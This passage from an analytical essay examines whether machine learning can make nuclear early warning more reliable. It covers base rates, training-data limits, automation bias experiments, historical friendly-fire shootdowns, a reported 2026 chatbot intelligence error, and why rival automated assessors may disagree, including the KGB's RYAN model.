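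Requiring several sensors to agree also makes a system more likely to miss a real event. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome," in the ground software for American sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The table shows this trade-off for the two sensors in the illustration, assuming that their misses are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms, no shared causes | False alarms, 1% shared |
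|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 1 day in 500 | 1 day in 500 |
| Both must agree | 2% | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 91,000 |

Even if the two share some errors, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms by a factor of about 180, but it misses one attack in 50. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate should find that miss rate easy to accept, but it is harder to accept for a state that relies on launch on warning.

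### Why machine learning might help

Optimists can point to large archives of recorded missile tracks. A classifier can use them to learn how a reflection moves or how a particular missile accelerates, including patterns no engineer would think to write as a rule. It can also apply the same test at any hour.

Hruby and Miller suggest several uses for software. It could compare an infrared signal with earlier launches from the same place to check whether a missile there is credible. It could distinguish missiles from decoys and unfamiliar objects faster than people can. It could also look for patterns of error in the warning system itself and diagnose a failing sensor. This last use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because such a program might have flagged the faulty chip of June 1980 within seconds.

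In a January 2025 debate reported by Breaking Defense, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that using software to classify threats and calculate flight paths faster would leave leaders more time to decide. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise a similar argument from other scholars, who expect more accurate and timely warning to make nuclear crises more stable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities of AI for nuclear security.

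Automation has also made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out. The comparison with early warning has limits, since an autopilot mostly handles conditions that engineers can test repeatedly. But these examples do show that software can improve safety even where a failure would be disastrous, if conditions are predictable.

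### What the training data leave out

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote that 2019 paper with two others, argued against Mineiro in their debate. He asked what data anyone could use to train software for a nuclear war, since there has never been one between nuclear-armed states. He said self-driving cars have far more data on their task and still drive into parked vehicles.

The two speakers were partly discussing different tasks. Mineiro's examples were recognising a missile and working out its path, which software can learn from plenty of real launches. Recent wars have presumably added recordings of many missiles fired at once. Scharre's objection is strongest for software that judges whether a rival is about to attack, because there are no recorded nuclear first strikes from which to learn what the preparations look like.

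The objection that real attack data is scarce still has some force for detection. A test launch usually involves one missile from a known site in good conditions. A nuclear attack might involve hundreds, including types the attacker has rarely tested, along with decoys and jamming. Engineers can simulate such an attack, but Hruby and Miller consider simulated data no substitute for a large amount of real data. A simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about how an attack would look, so a classifier trained on it may recognise simulated attacks very accurately but real ones less well.

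A crisis could also change the harmless events that a warning system detects. This would be a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. McDonnell and colleagues warn that most available data come from ordinary peacetime competition, but leaders would need the software most in a crisis or war. Bombers might disperse, navies might jam radars, and conventional missiles might already be flying. A signal that was suspicious in peacetime could then be normal.

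The effect on an alarm's reliability could be large. Return to the detector that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and suppose that the strange conditions of a crisis raise this to one in 100. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its alarms would now be right 9 per cent of the time. Officers who relied on its peacetime record would think they were right half the time. (These numbers are again only an illustration, and the shift could equally make the software miss attacks.)

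Older software has this weakness too, as the alarms of 1960 and 1983 showed. Hruby and Miller think that machine learning usually covers more conditions than written rules if it has enough data. But its mistakes are harder to repair. Engineers could trace the 1980 alarms to one chip. A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numbers, and engineers can read every number and still not know why it classified a cloud as a missile. They can retrain it on more clouds, but they may not know what else the retraining changed.

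Scharre also said that people can respond flexibly to novelty and AI cannot. That is too sweeping for all AI, but it is a fair worry about a classifier trained only on a fixed archive. A program that scores infrared signals has no information about why anyone would begin a war with five missiles, a question Petrov could consider.

### Deliberate deception

A rival may also try to cause errors. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that extra training on such images reduces the problem but that there was no known solution. An attacker could also tamper with the training data so that the software learns incorrect patterns. Hruby and Miller note that such tampering is often hard to detect until the software makes a mistake.

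Fooling a warning satellite would be harder than fooling an image classifier in a laboratory, because the attacker would need either to put a convincing heat source in the right place or to tamper with the data after the sensor had collected them. Tampering with the data looks easier, and it would do more damage if several sensors shared one processing system.

A rival planning an attack would have little reason to create a false alarm that might lead to its own destruction, and more reason to hide a real launch. A third party, however, might want to make two enemies fight, and Hruby and Miller consider the possibility that someone could fake signals of an incoming attack as a diversion. A War on the Rocks article adds that an enemy could cause a series of false alarms to make operators reluctant to declare an emergency when the real attack came. If engineers responded to those alarms by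 raising the threshold or retraining the classifier to ignore such signals, the software would become less sensitive too.

### What does a confidence score mean?

The Pentagon recently requested threat-assessment software that attaches confidence scores to its alerts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Such scores are well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten events scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Engineers can check this for missile tracks, because they eventually learn which tracks were real, but not for nuclear attacks.

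Even for tracks, a score can mislead if the proportion of real tracks in the training data differs from that in operation. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, a common way to help it learn about rare events, and then use it where there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one. A track that it scores at 99 per cent would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being real. Correcting the score is simple when the true proportion is known. For an attack, the correction would require the base rate, which again means guessing how likely the rival is to strike.

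The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that generative AI, which produces text and other content, can present false information confidently. Such software could affect an attack assessment if it summarised the intelligence that officers used to interpret a warning, though there is no public evidence that it decides whether a satellite has detected a missile.

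### What have tests found?

No error rate seems to be public for a machine-learning classifier in operational use for missile warning in any country. The best available numbers still come from the American false-track trial, which predates 2025. When Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software in September 2025, it announced better speed and accuracy but gave no figure for either. In its 2026 request, the Pentagon set a time limit in seconds, but for accuracy, according to Military Times, it asked for "significant" improvements over existing systems.

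A recent test in radio astronomy gives an idea of what a useful published result would look like. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examined a neural network that searches for signs of alien technology in data from the Breakthrough Listen project. On clean data, the network's false-alarm rate was about 1.3 per cent. The test then added five kinds of artificial interference at different strengths, and the rate stayed near 1.3 per cent for four of them.

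On the fifth kind of interference, the false-alarm rate reached 62.7 per cent. This interference was a straight line drifting across the radio channels, much like some genuine signals, and the network accepted it about as often as it detected real ones. The rate was highest at a moderate strength and only 2 per cent at eight times that strength, so a test using only strong interference would have missed the problem.

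Missile warning uses different sensors and software, so the percentages do not carry over, but the pattern probably does. A low average false-alarm rate can hide one kind of harmless event that the classifier mistakes for an attack most of the time, and an adversary who found it would have no reason to use any other kind.

Measuring the true rate from experience would take too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gives a false attack warning on fewer than one day in 10,000, its operators would need about 82 years without one. Engineers can get some of that experience sooner by replaying old sensor data through new software, which would test it against decades of sunlight, falling debris and missile tests. Governments could publish at least some of the results. Replaying old data would not test the software against a nuclear attack or a crisis unlike those in the archive,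 so engineers would have to rely on simulations for those.

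## Do people catch the errors of an automated assessment?

Engineers cannot test warning software against every situation, so some errors will reach the officers who read its output. People do catch such errors. In June 1980 and again in 1983, officers rejected false attack warnings within minutes. But people are less reliable when time is short, when the machine is usually right, and when it is their only source of information about the event, and all three could easily be true at once in a nuclear alarm.

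Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish two forms in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, such as passing on a false alarm. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a real missile that software had filtered out. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when one has evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

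### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking a machine that is nearly always right is mostly wasted effort. But it means that better software may improve safety less than its error rate suggests. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's errors from 100 to 10, while the share that staff fail to catch rises from a tenth to a half. The number of uncaught errors then falls only from ten to five. (The numbers are an illustration.)

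Repeated false alarms have the opposite effect and make operators distrust the system. False missile tracks so outnumber real ones that an operator who dismissed every track without looking would almost always be right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a system more once it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. No public study seems to have measured this among missile-warning staff, though Hart and Goldwater worried about something similar in 1980. A filter that removed most of the false tracks would probably reduce the distrust, but it might increase automation bias.

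### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

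People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to know its limits. That may be right, but the measure includes changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

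Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university.

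| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for early warning. It covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. By this estimate, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the machine's wrong advice.

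The last row is probably not strong evidence of distrust, because its count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted that answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice of either kind, and the published total is 1,592. If the count does include agreement, someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figure would then not measure distrust, and it could hide a real difference between the groups.

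Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better performance, though they say they cannot prove it. After they controlled for the difference between the two groups, a person's background in AI did not predict whether that person followed wrong advice, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. West Point also selects its students, and these cadets had volunteered in return for a small course credit.

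Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a better-tested aid would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment both aids were wrong equally often. A warning officer who relies on a "high confidence" label could likewise place extra trust in an assessment that is no more accurate than others.

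The task was also much easier than attack assessment. The participants were cadets rather than serving warning officers, no lives depended on their answers, and the advice was wrong about half the time. The experiment did not test errors of omission. It does show that some people are better than others at resisting a machine's mistakes, which gives armed forces a reason to test their own warning crews.

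### What does an officer's agreement add?

When the computer and the duty officer both report an attack, a leader might treat their reports as two separate pieces of evidence. How much the officer's report adds to the computer's depends on how often the officer would have accepted a false alarm. The formula for the chance that an alarm is true also applies here if the officer is treated as a second detector.

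Suppose an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being true and the officer accepts 90 per cent of true alarms. If the officer also accepts 18 per cent of false ones, agreement raises the chance of an attack to 83 per cent. If the officer accepts only 8 per cent of false ones, it rises to 92 per cent. An officer who accepts everything leaves it at 50 per cent. (The 18 and 8 per cent come from the aircraft experiment and are only an illustration here.)

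The calculation assumes that the officer is no more likely to accept this false alarm than any other. But the false alarms most likely to reach a person are those that closely resemble an attack, and they may mislead the officer for the same reason that the software misclassified them. An officer who sees only the computer's display is therefore a weak check on its assessment.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

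During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The full report is secret, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

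The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each target. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but two is a large number compared with nine missile engagements.

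Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, made the base-rate argument more plainly in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the skies and almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. Crews could have used this knowledge to question the software, but only if they had realised that the "missile" on the screen might be an aircraft.

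Battery crews had little help in catching errors. An electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which lets friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The Defense Science Board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery crew had 60 seconds to decide about the Tornado. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty IFF transponder and concluded that the battery crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

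The human check failed even though the crew was present and followed its rules. Automation bias only partly explains this. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, which seems to describe the Patriot case. The same automatic procedures had also helped the batteries engage every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they were defending, and those missiles caused no damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but a crew that stopped to question every target might have let a real missile through.

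### The USS Vincennes, 1988

More human judgement is not always safer. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The data from the ship's Aegis combat system on the aircraft's movements were largely correct, but the crew misread them.

After the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the airliner had been below 9,000 feet, diving and outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that it had been at 10,000 feet, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.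 *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later study, says the missiles hit at 13,500 feet, which also fits a climbing aircraft.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that the inquiry attributed the misreadings to the stress of combat. The crew had first come under fire that morning, in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. A crewman also reported an identification signal used by military aircraft.

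Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's height and speed but had not identified it, so this was not simply a case of people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "correctly identified" the aircraft as a civilian airliner, which goes further than Crowe's account of the inquiry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe said the aircraft would have kept the label "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without the crewman's report.

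The way the system labelled aircraft may also have contributed. *The Vicennes incident* explores the possibility that the confusion came from a mix-up between the numbers the computer assigned to Flight 655 and another aircraft. A sailor who looked up the wrong number could have read out accurate data about a different aircraft that was descending.

The false report that the aircraft was descending probably influenced the captain's decision to fire less than its fame suggests, because it came 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, when he already had permission. The kind of evidence he was looking for mattered more. Crowe explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. By that standard, any doubt counted in favour of firing.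 Launch on warning could create the same problem if leaders began to require proof that an alarm was false.

Two nearby American frigates, the Sides and the Montgomery, reported that their radars had shown the airliner flying level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. Their radars were less accurate than the cruiser's, but accurate enough to show that the airliner was not diving.

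### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy Super Hornet during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Link 16, the data link that shares information about aircraft between ships, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, but two jets were still returning, labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators partly blamed a "false belief" that the link and the IFF system were working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

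A military lawyer was the first person in the strike group to notice that something was wrong, after seeing friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

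### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, 2026

The most recent case involves generative AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) says that an American intelligence report wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

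The Indian Express reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, along with other open and classified material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report. By the time officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the error, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air.

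The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer might have questioned a page of chatbot output. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, this report instead arrived in a standard format that commanders are used to treating as reliable. That format normally suggests that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but here it was only presentation.

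The story relies on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and no official account seems to have appeared since. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the false report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. Some retellings make stronger claims. According to the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the false report was that the ship carried nuclear arms.

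This case is closer to estimating a rival's intentions than to missile warning, because no sensor reported a launch and no commander had to decide before warheads landed. The people who caught the error had the original material and enough time to read it. Only The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with the discovery. That would fit a claim in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* that younger analysts were more inclined to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. But nobody has explained publicly why officials decided to look again, so the discovery may have been luck.

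### What would a warning officer need?

People most need separate evidence to catch an automated assessment's errors. Strategic Air Command had such evidence from direct sensor feeds in June 1980, but a Patriot crew had no comparable check. Showing warning officers each sensor's detections alongside any combined score would help, although the crew of the USS Vincennes misread good data from their own ship.

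Officers also need time to use the evidence. Faster software could give them more time, but only if commanders let them spend it on checking. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. AI may also reduce the number of people who look at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit in which 20 people using AI matched the targeting performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Some of the staff no longer needed would only have moved data around, but others might have noticed a mistake.

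An officer who knows how a system fails can better judge when to doubt it. Petrov knew that his satellites were new and imperfect, while the Gettysburg's crew wrongly believed that their equipment was working. It is harder to learn how machine learning fails, because its mistakes may not resemble one another. Crews could practise on recorded errors, including some in which the software reports high confidence, but if every exercise contains an error, they will learn to expect one.

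Finally, an officer must be free to disagree with the machine, and that depends partly on who takes the blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If an alarm goes up the chain unless an officer stops it, letting it through counts as inaction. An officer who stops a real warning could cause a country to lose its missiles, while one who passes on a false warning has followed procedure. Even a well-trained officer with good reason to doubt the alarm might therefore let it through and leave the decision to someone with less time and less knowledge of the system.

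## Why do automated assessors on opposing sides contradict each other?

Automated assessors on opposing sides can reach estimates that cannot both be right, even if neither has a fault, because they have different evidence and may start from different views of how likely an attack is. Like a human officer, each can check an alarm against its own country's sensors, but not against what the rival government knows about its own plans. Neither side can safely believe what the other says about itself.

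Nobody seems to have reported two automated assessors contradicting each other. The closest case dates from the early 1980s, when the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, used a computer model to judge how exposed the Soviet Union was to an American first strike. American analysts, who had no such model, concluded that Soviet leaders did not really fear such a strike.

### Three kinds of contradiction

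Two assessors can reach contradictory conclusions about one event because they have different data. Suppose a country moves its nuclear bombers for an exercise. Its own software has the exercise schedule and labels the flights as training. The rival's software has only radar tracks and intercepted signals, and labels the same flights as preparation for an attack.

Two assessors can give different probabilities without either making a mistake, because one may have information the other lacks. For example, someone who has looked at a face-down card and someone who hasn't will give different chances that it is an ace. The danger comes when a government acts on the estimate made with less information.

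Two assessors can also each wrongly judge that the other country is about to attack. Each judgement conflicts with what the other government knows about its own plans, although the two judgements are compatible, because two countries could both be planning an attack.

Estimates of who would win can conflict too. If software in each capital gives its own country a 70 per cent chance of victory, the two chances add up to 140 per cent, even though both countries cannot win. This contradiction matters more for a conventional war that might turn nuclear than for an all-out nuclear war, which both sides would lose. It could also matter to a leader comparing the results of striking first and striking second.

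### The same evidence, two answers

The effect of a starting estimate is easiest to see in odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean one chance of an attack for every 1,000 chances of none. An assessor updates them with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if an attack were coming than if it were not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The table applies this to two assessors that receive identical evidence but start from different odds. (The numbers here and in the next few examples are illustrations.)

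| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 20 |
| After evidence 50 times likelier under attack | 1 to 20, or about 5% | 2.5 to 1, or about 71% |
| After evidence 50,000 times likelier under attack | 50 to 1, or about 98% | 2,500 to 1, or more than 99.9% |

Both assessors have calculated correctly, but from different starting estimates. To reach the 71 per cent that B reaches with evidence 50 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it is not, A would need evidence 2,500 times more likely. Overwhelming evidence brings their assessments close together, but in a nuclear crisis it might arrive only with the first explosions. Until then, the assessor that started closer to the true base rate gives the better answer.

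Suppose two rivals each start with odds of 1 to 100 that the other is attacking, and each then receives evidence that is 200 times more likely if there is an attack than if there is not. Both reach odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent, although neither plans to attack.

Evidence that is 200 times more likely during an attack than without one can appear on at most one in 200 occasions when there is no attack. If the two assessors' evidence were independent, it would mislead both at once on at most one in 40,000 such occasions. But rivals in a crisis react to the same events, and often to each other, so their errors are not independent.

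The ratio of 200 may also be wrong. Suppose it comes from a country that would disperse its bombers in 80 per cent of the weeks before an attack but in only 0.4 per cent of ordinary weeks. If a rival had just held a large exercise near the country's border, the country might disperse its bombers out of fear 40 per cent of the time, even if it planned no attack. The ratio would then be only 2, and the dispersal would raise the chance of an attack from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, not to 67 per cent. The rival's assessor would have no basis for this correction if it had no record of the exercise.

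### The same probability, different alarms

Two countries can also appear to disagree when they differ only in their thresholds. If M is the cost of a missed attack and F is the cost of a false alarm, it makes sense to raise the alarm when the probability of an attack is greater than

F / (F + M)

Suppose both assessors put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. One government considers a missed attack 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold for raising the alarm is about 2 per cent, and it raises it. The other considers the two errors equally bad, so its threshold is 50 per cent and it does nothing. An outside observer who saw one country on alert and the other calm might conclude that the two governments disagreed about the facts.

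Disagreements about how likely an attack is and disagreements about how much risk is tolerable need different remedies. Sharing satellite data could correct a government that wrongly believes an attack is 71 per cent likely. It would do little for a government that correctly believes the chance is 5 per cent but finds that intolerable because its missiles would not survive a first strike. That government needs missiles that are harder to destroy. If software reports only an alert level and not the probability behind it, nobody can tell which kind of disagreement a country has.

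### Why real estimates diverge

The best public evidence on why rivals' estimates diverge comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board, which reviews American intelligence for the president, spent a year studying a period in the early 1980s when Soviet officials said, in public and in secret, that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

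Sometimes the two sides had different figures for the same weapon. In late 1983 NATO introduced the Pershing II, an American missile with a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany. But Warsaw Pact sources gave its range as 2,500 kilometres, enough to strike the Soviet leadership with perhaps eight minutes' warning. Two programs that calculated correctly from these ranges would have given opposite answers about whether the missile could destroy the Soviet command posts around Moscow.

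Knowing one's own secret plans can make it harder to judge what a rival fears. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He could judge American intentions well, but Soviet leaders did not have his information. An automated assessor with access to its own government's war plans could make the same mistake if it assumed the rival had seen them too.

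The two sides drew their starting estimates from different histories. In 1984 a senior Soviet officer, Sergei Akhromeyev, compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. In Warsaw Pact exercises that rehearsed a NATO surprise attack, the attack always began from a large training manoeuvre, before NATO reached full readiness. Soviet doctrine included the same method for a pre-emptive Soviet attack. Software trained on those exercises would treat a NATO manoeuvre as a sign of war. American analysts expected a real attack to follow a long and visible mobilisation, so their software would probably have looked for different signs.

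Neither side kept a proper record of how its own actions looked from outside. Many American officials told the Board that they could not match secret American military activity with possible Soviet responses. Commanders also had wide freedom in how they exercised their forces, and some used it aggressively. A model with data on the Soviet alerts but not on the American exercises could classify the alerts only as aggression, propaganda or chance.

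Deception made the evidence less reliable on both sides. The FBI noted that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had supplied material that could suggest the United States meant to strike first. Some American intelligence officials suspected that the whole war scare was a Soviet deception and that Moscow had meant its secret orders to leak, though American analysts strongly doubted this in a 1985 estimate. An assessor that treats deception as likely can discount almost any evidence that conflicts with its existing view.

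Washington and Moscow also had no good way to compare evidence. McFarlane asked why the Soviets had not raised their fears through diplomats, but Moscow had refused to receive an emissary Reagan sent with a message for the Soviet leader. Even allies struggled to compare evidence. When the British ambassador took his government's concerns to the State Department in 1984, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". These conversations took months, whereas two warning centres disputing a missile track would have minutes.

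### What would force agreement?

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they started with the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have different evidence and never show it to each other.

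The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts the chance of an attack at 71 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. Call M the set of possible situations that this common knowledge leaves open. Whichever of those situations is the real one, A's evidence would lead A to 71 per cent, so the average chance of an attack over the whole of M must be 71 per cent. The same reasoning about B gives an average of 5 per cent. But A and B started with the same probabilities, so they must get the same average:

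P(attack, given M) = A's figure = B's figure

A disagreement of 71 versus 5 per cent is therefore impossible under these conditions. An assessor should treat a different figure from an equally good reasoner as evidence, and keep adjusting its own until no difference is left.

Rivals meet almost none of the theorem's conditions. The assessors that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 20 do not share a prior, so they could exchange every piece of evidence and still disagree. Governments also keep their attack assessments secret, and each would need to be confident that the other's software processed evidence correctly. Even if the theorem applied, two assessors with the same mistaken prior could agree on a wrong figure.

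The two rivals that both reached 67 per cent do share a prior, but neither knows that the other government has no plan to attack. If each could be certain of this, both estimates would fall sharply. But a government is about as likely to deny planning an attack whether or not it is planning one, so a denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

### Why rivals hide what would settle the matter

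The political scientist James Fearon asked a related question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995): why do rational governments sometimes fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting? Such a settlement should usually exist, because war destroys things that both sides value.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If they agree that the first would win 70 per cent of the time, the first expects 50 from a war (70 minus 20) and the second expects 10 (30 minus 20). Those amounts total 60, so they can divide the 100 in a way that gives each country more than that. But if each believes it would win 80 per cent of the time, each expects 60 from a war. Those amounts total 120, so no division of the 100 can give both countries as much as they expect from fighting.

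Showing each other their forces and plans should correct the two sides' excessive optimism, but Fearon argues that each has reasons to misrepresent what it privately knows about its strength and willingness to fight. A government that exaggerates its resolve may get a better settlement. One that reveals a real advantage, such as where its submarines patrol, may lose that advantage once the other side finds a counter. Each side therefore has grounds to disbelieve the other's claims.

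Fearon's bargaining model fits a dispute over territory better than a nuclear exchange, in which the damage would outweigh almost anything at stake. He also argues that if attacking first brings a large enough advantage, neither side can credibly promise not to do it, even when both know all the facts. His point about concealment still applies to nuclear forces, and it is a particular problem for the weaker side. A government that fears its missiles would not survive a first strike can hardly prove that its fear is sincere by showing its rival how vulnerable the missiles are. The Soviet Union seems to have been in this position by 1984.

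### The KGB's model of relative power

RYAN is the name of both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect signs of an American attack. It comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The American report uses VRYAN, where the V stands for "sudden" or "surprise".

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives the fullest public description of the model, based on secret sources whose names are redacted. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, that the balance of power had become too complicated to assess without one. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied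 secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The model gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result for 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and military chiefs would warn that they could not guarantee Soviet security |

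KGB analysts had at first hoped that technical progress would improve the score, but the score fell. The Politburo reportedly received the model's results every month.

The model measured Soviet weakness, not preparations for an attack. The analysts linked this weakness to war by assuming that the United States might strike if it became decisively superior. A stagnating Soviet economy could therefore bring the score closer to the danger level even if Washington's plans had not changed. There was strong reason to doubt the assumption, because the United States did not attack in the late 1940s, when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none. A model built from the lessons of the Second World War would have given that little weight.

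The model may have been about right about Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated it suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But even an accurate measure of vulnerability can be a badly misleading guide to how likely an attack is.

It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The Board suspected that it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers, but found no sign that the Politburo had tied the model to military plans or prepared any response to its scores. One partly censored passage refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The words before this reference are missing and the Board found no matching plan, so the passage is poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have launched a war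 because of a low score.

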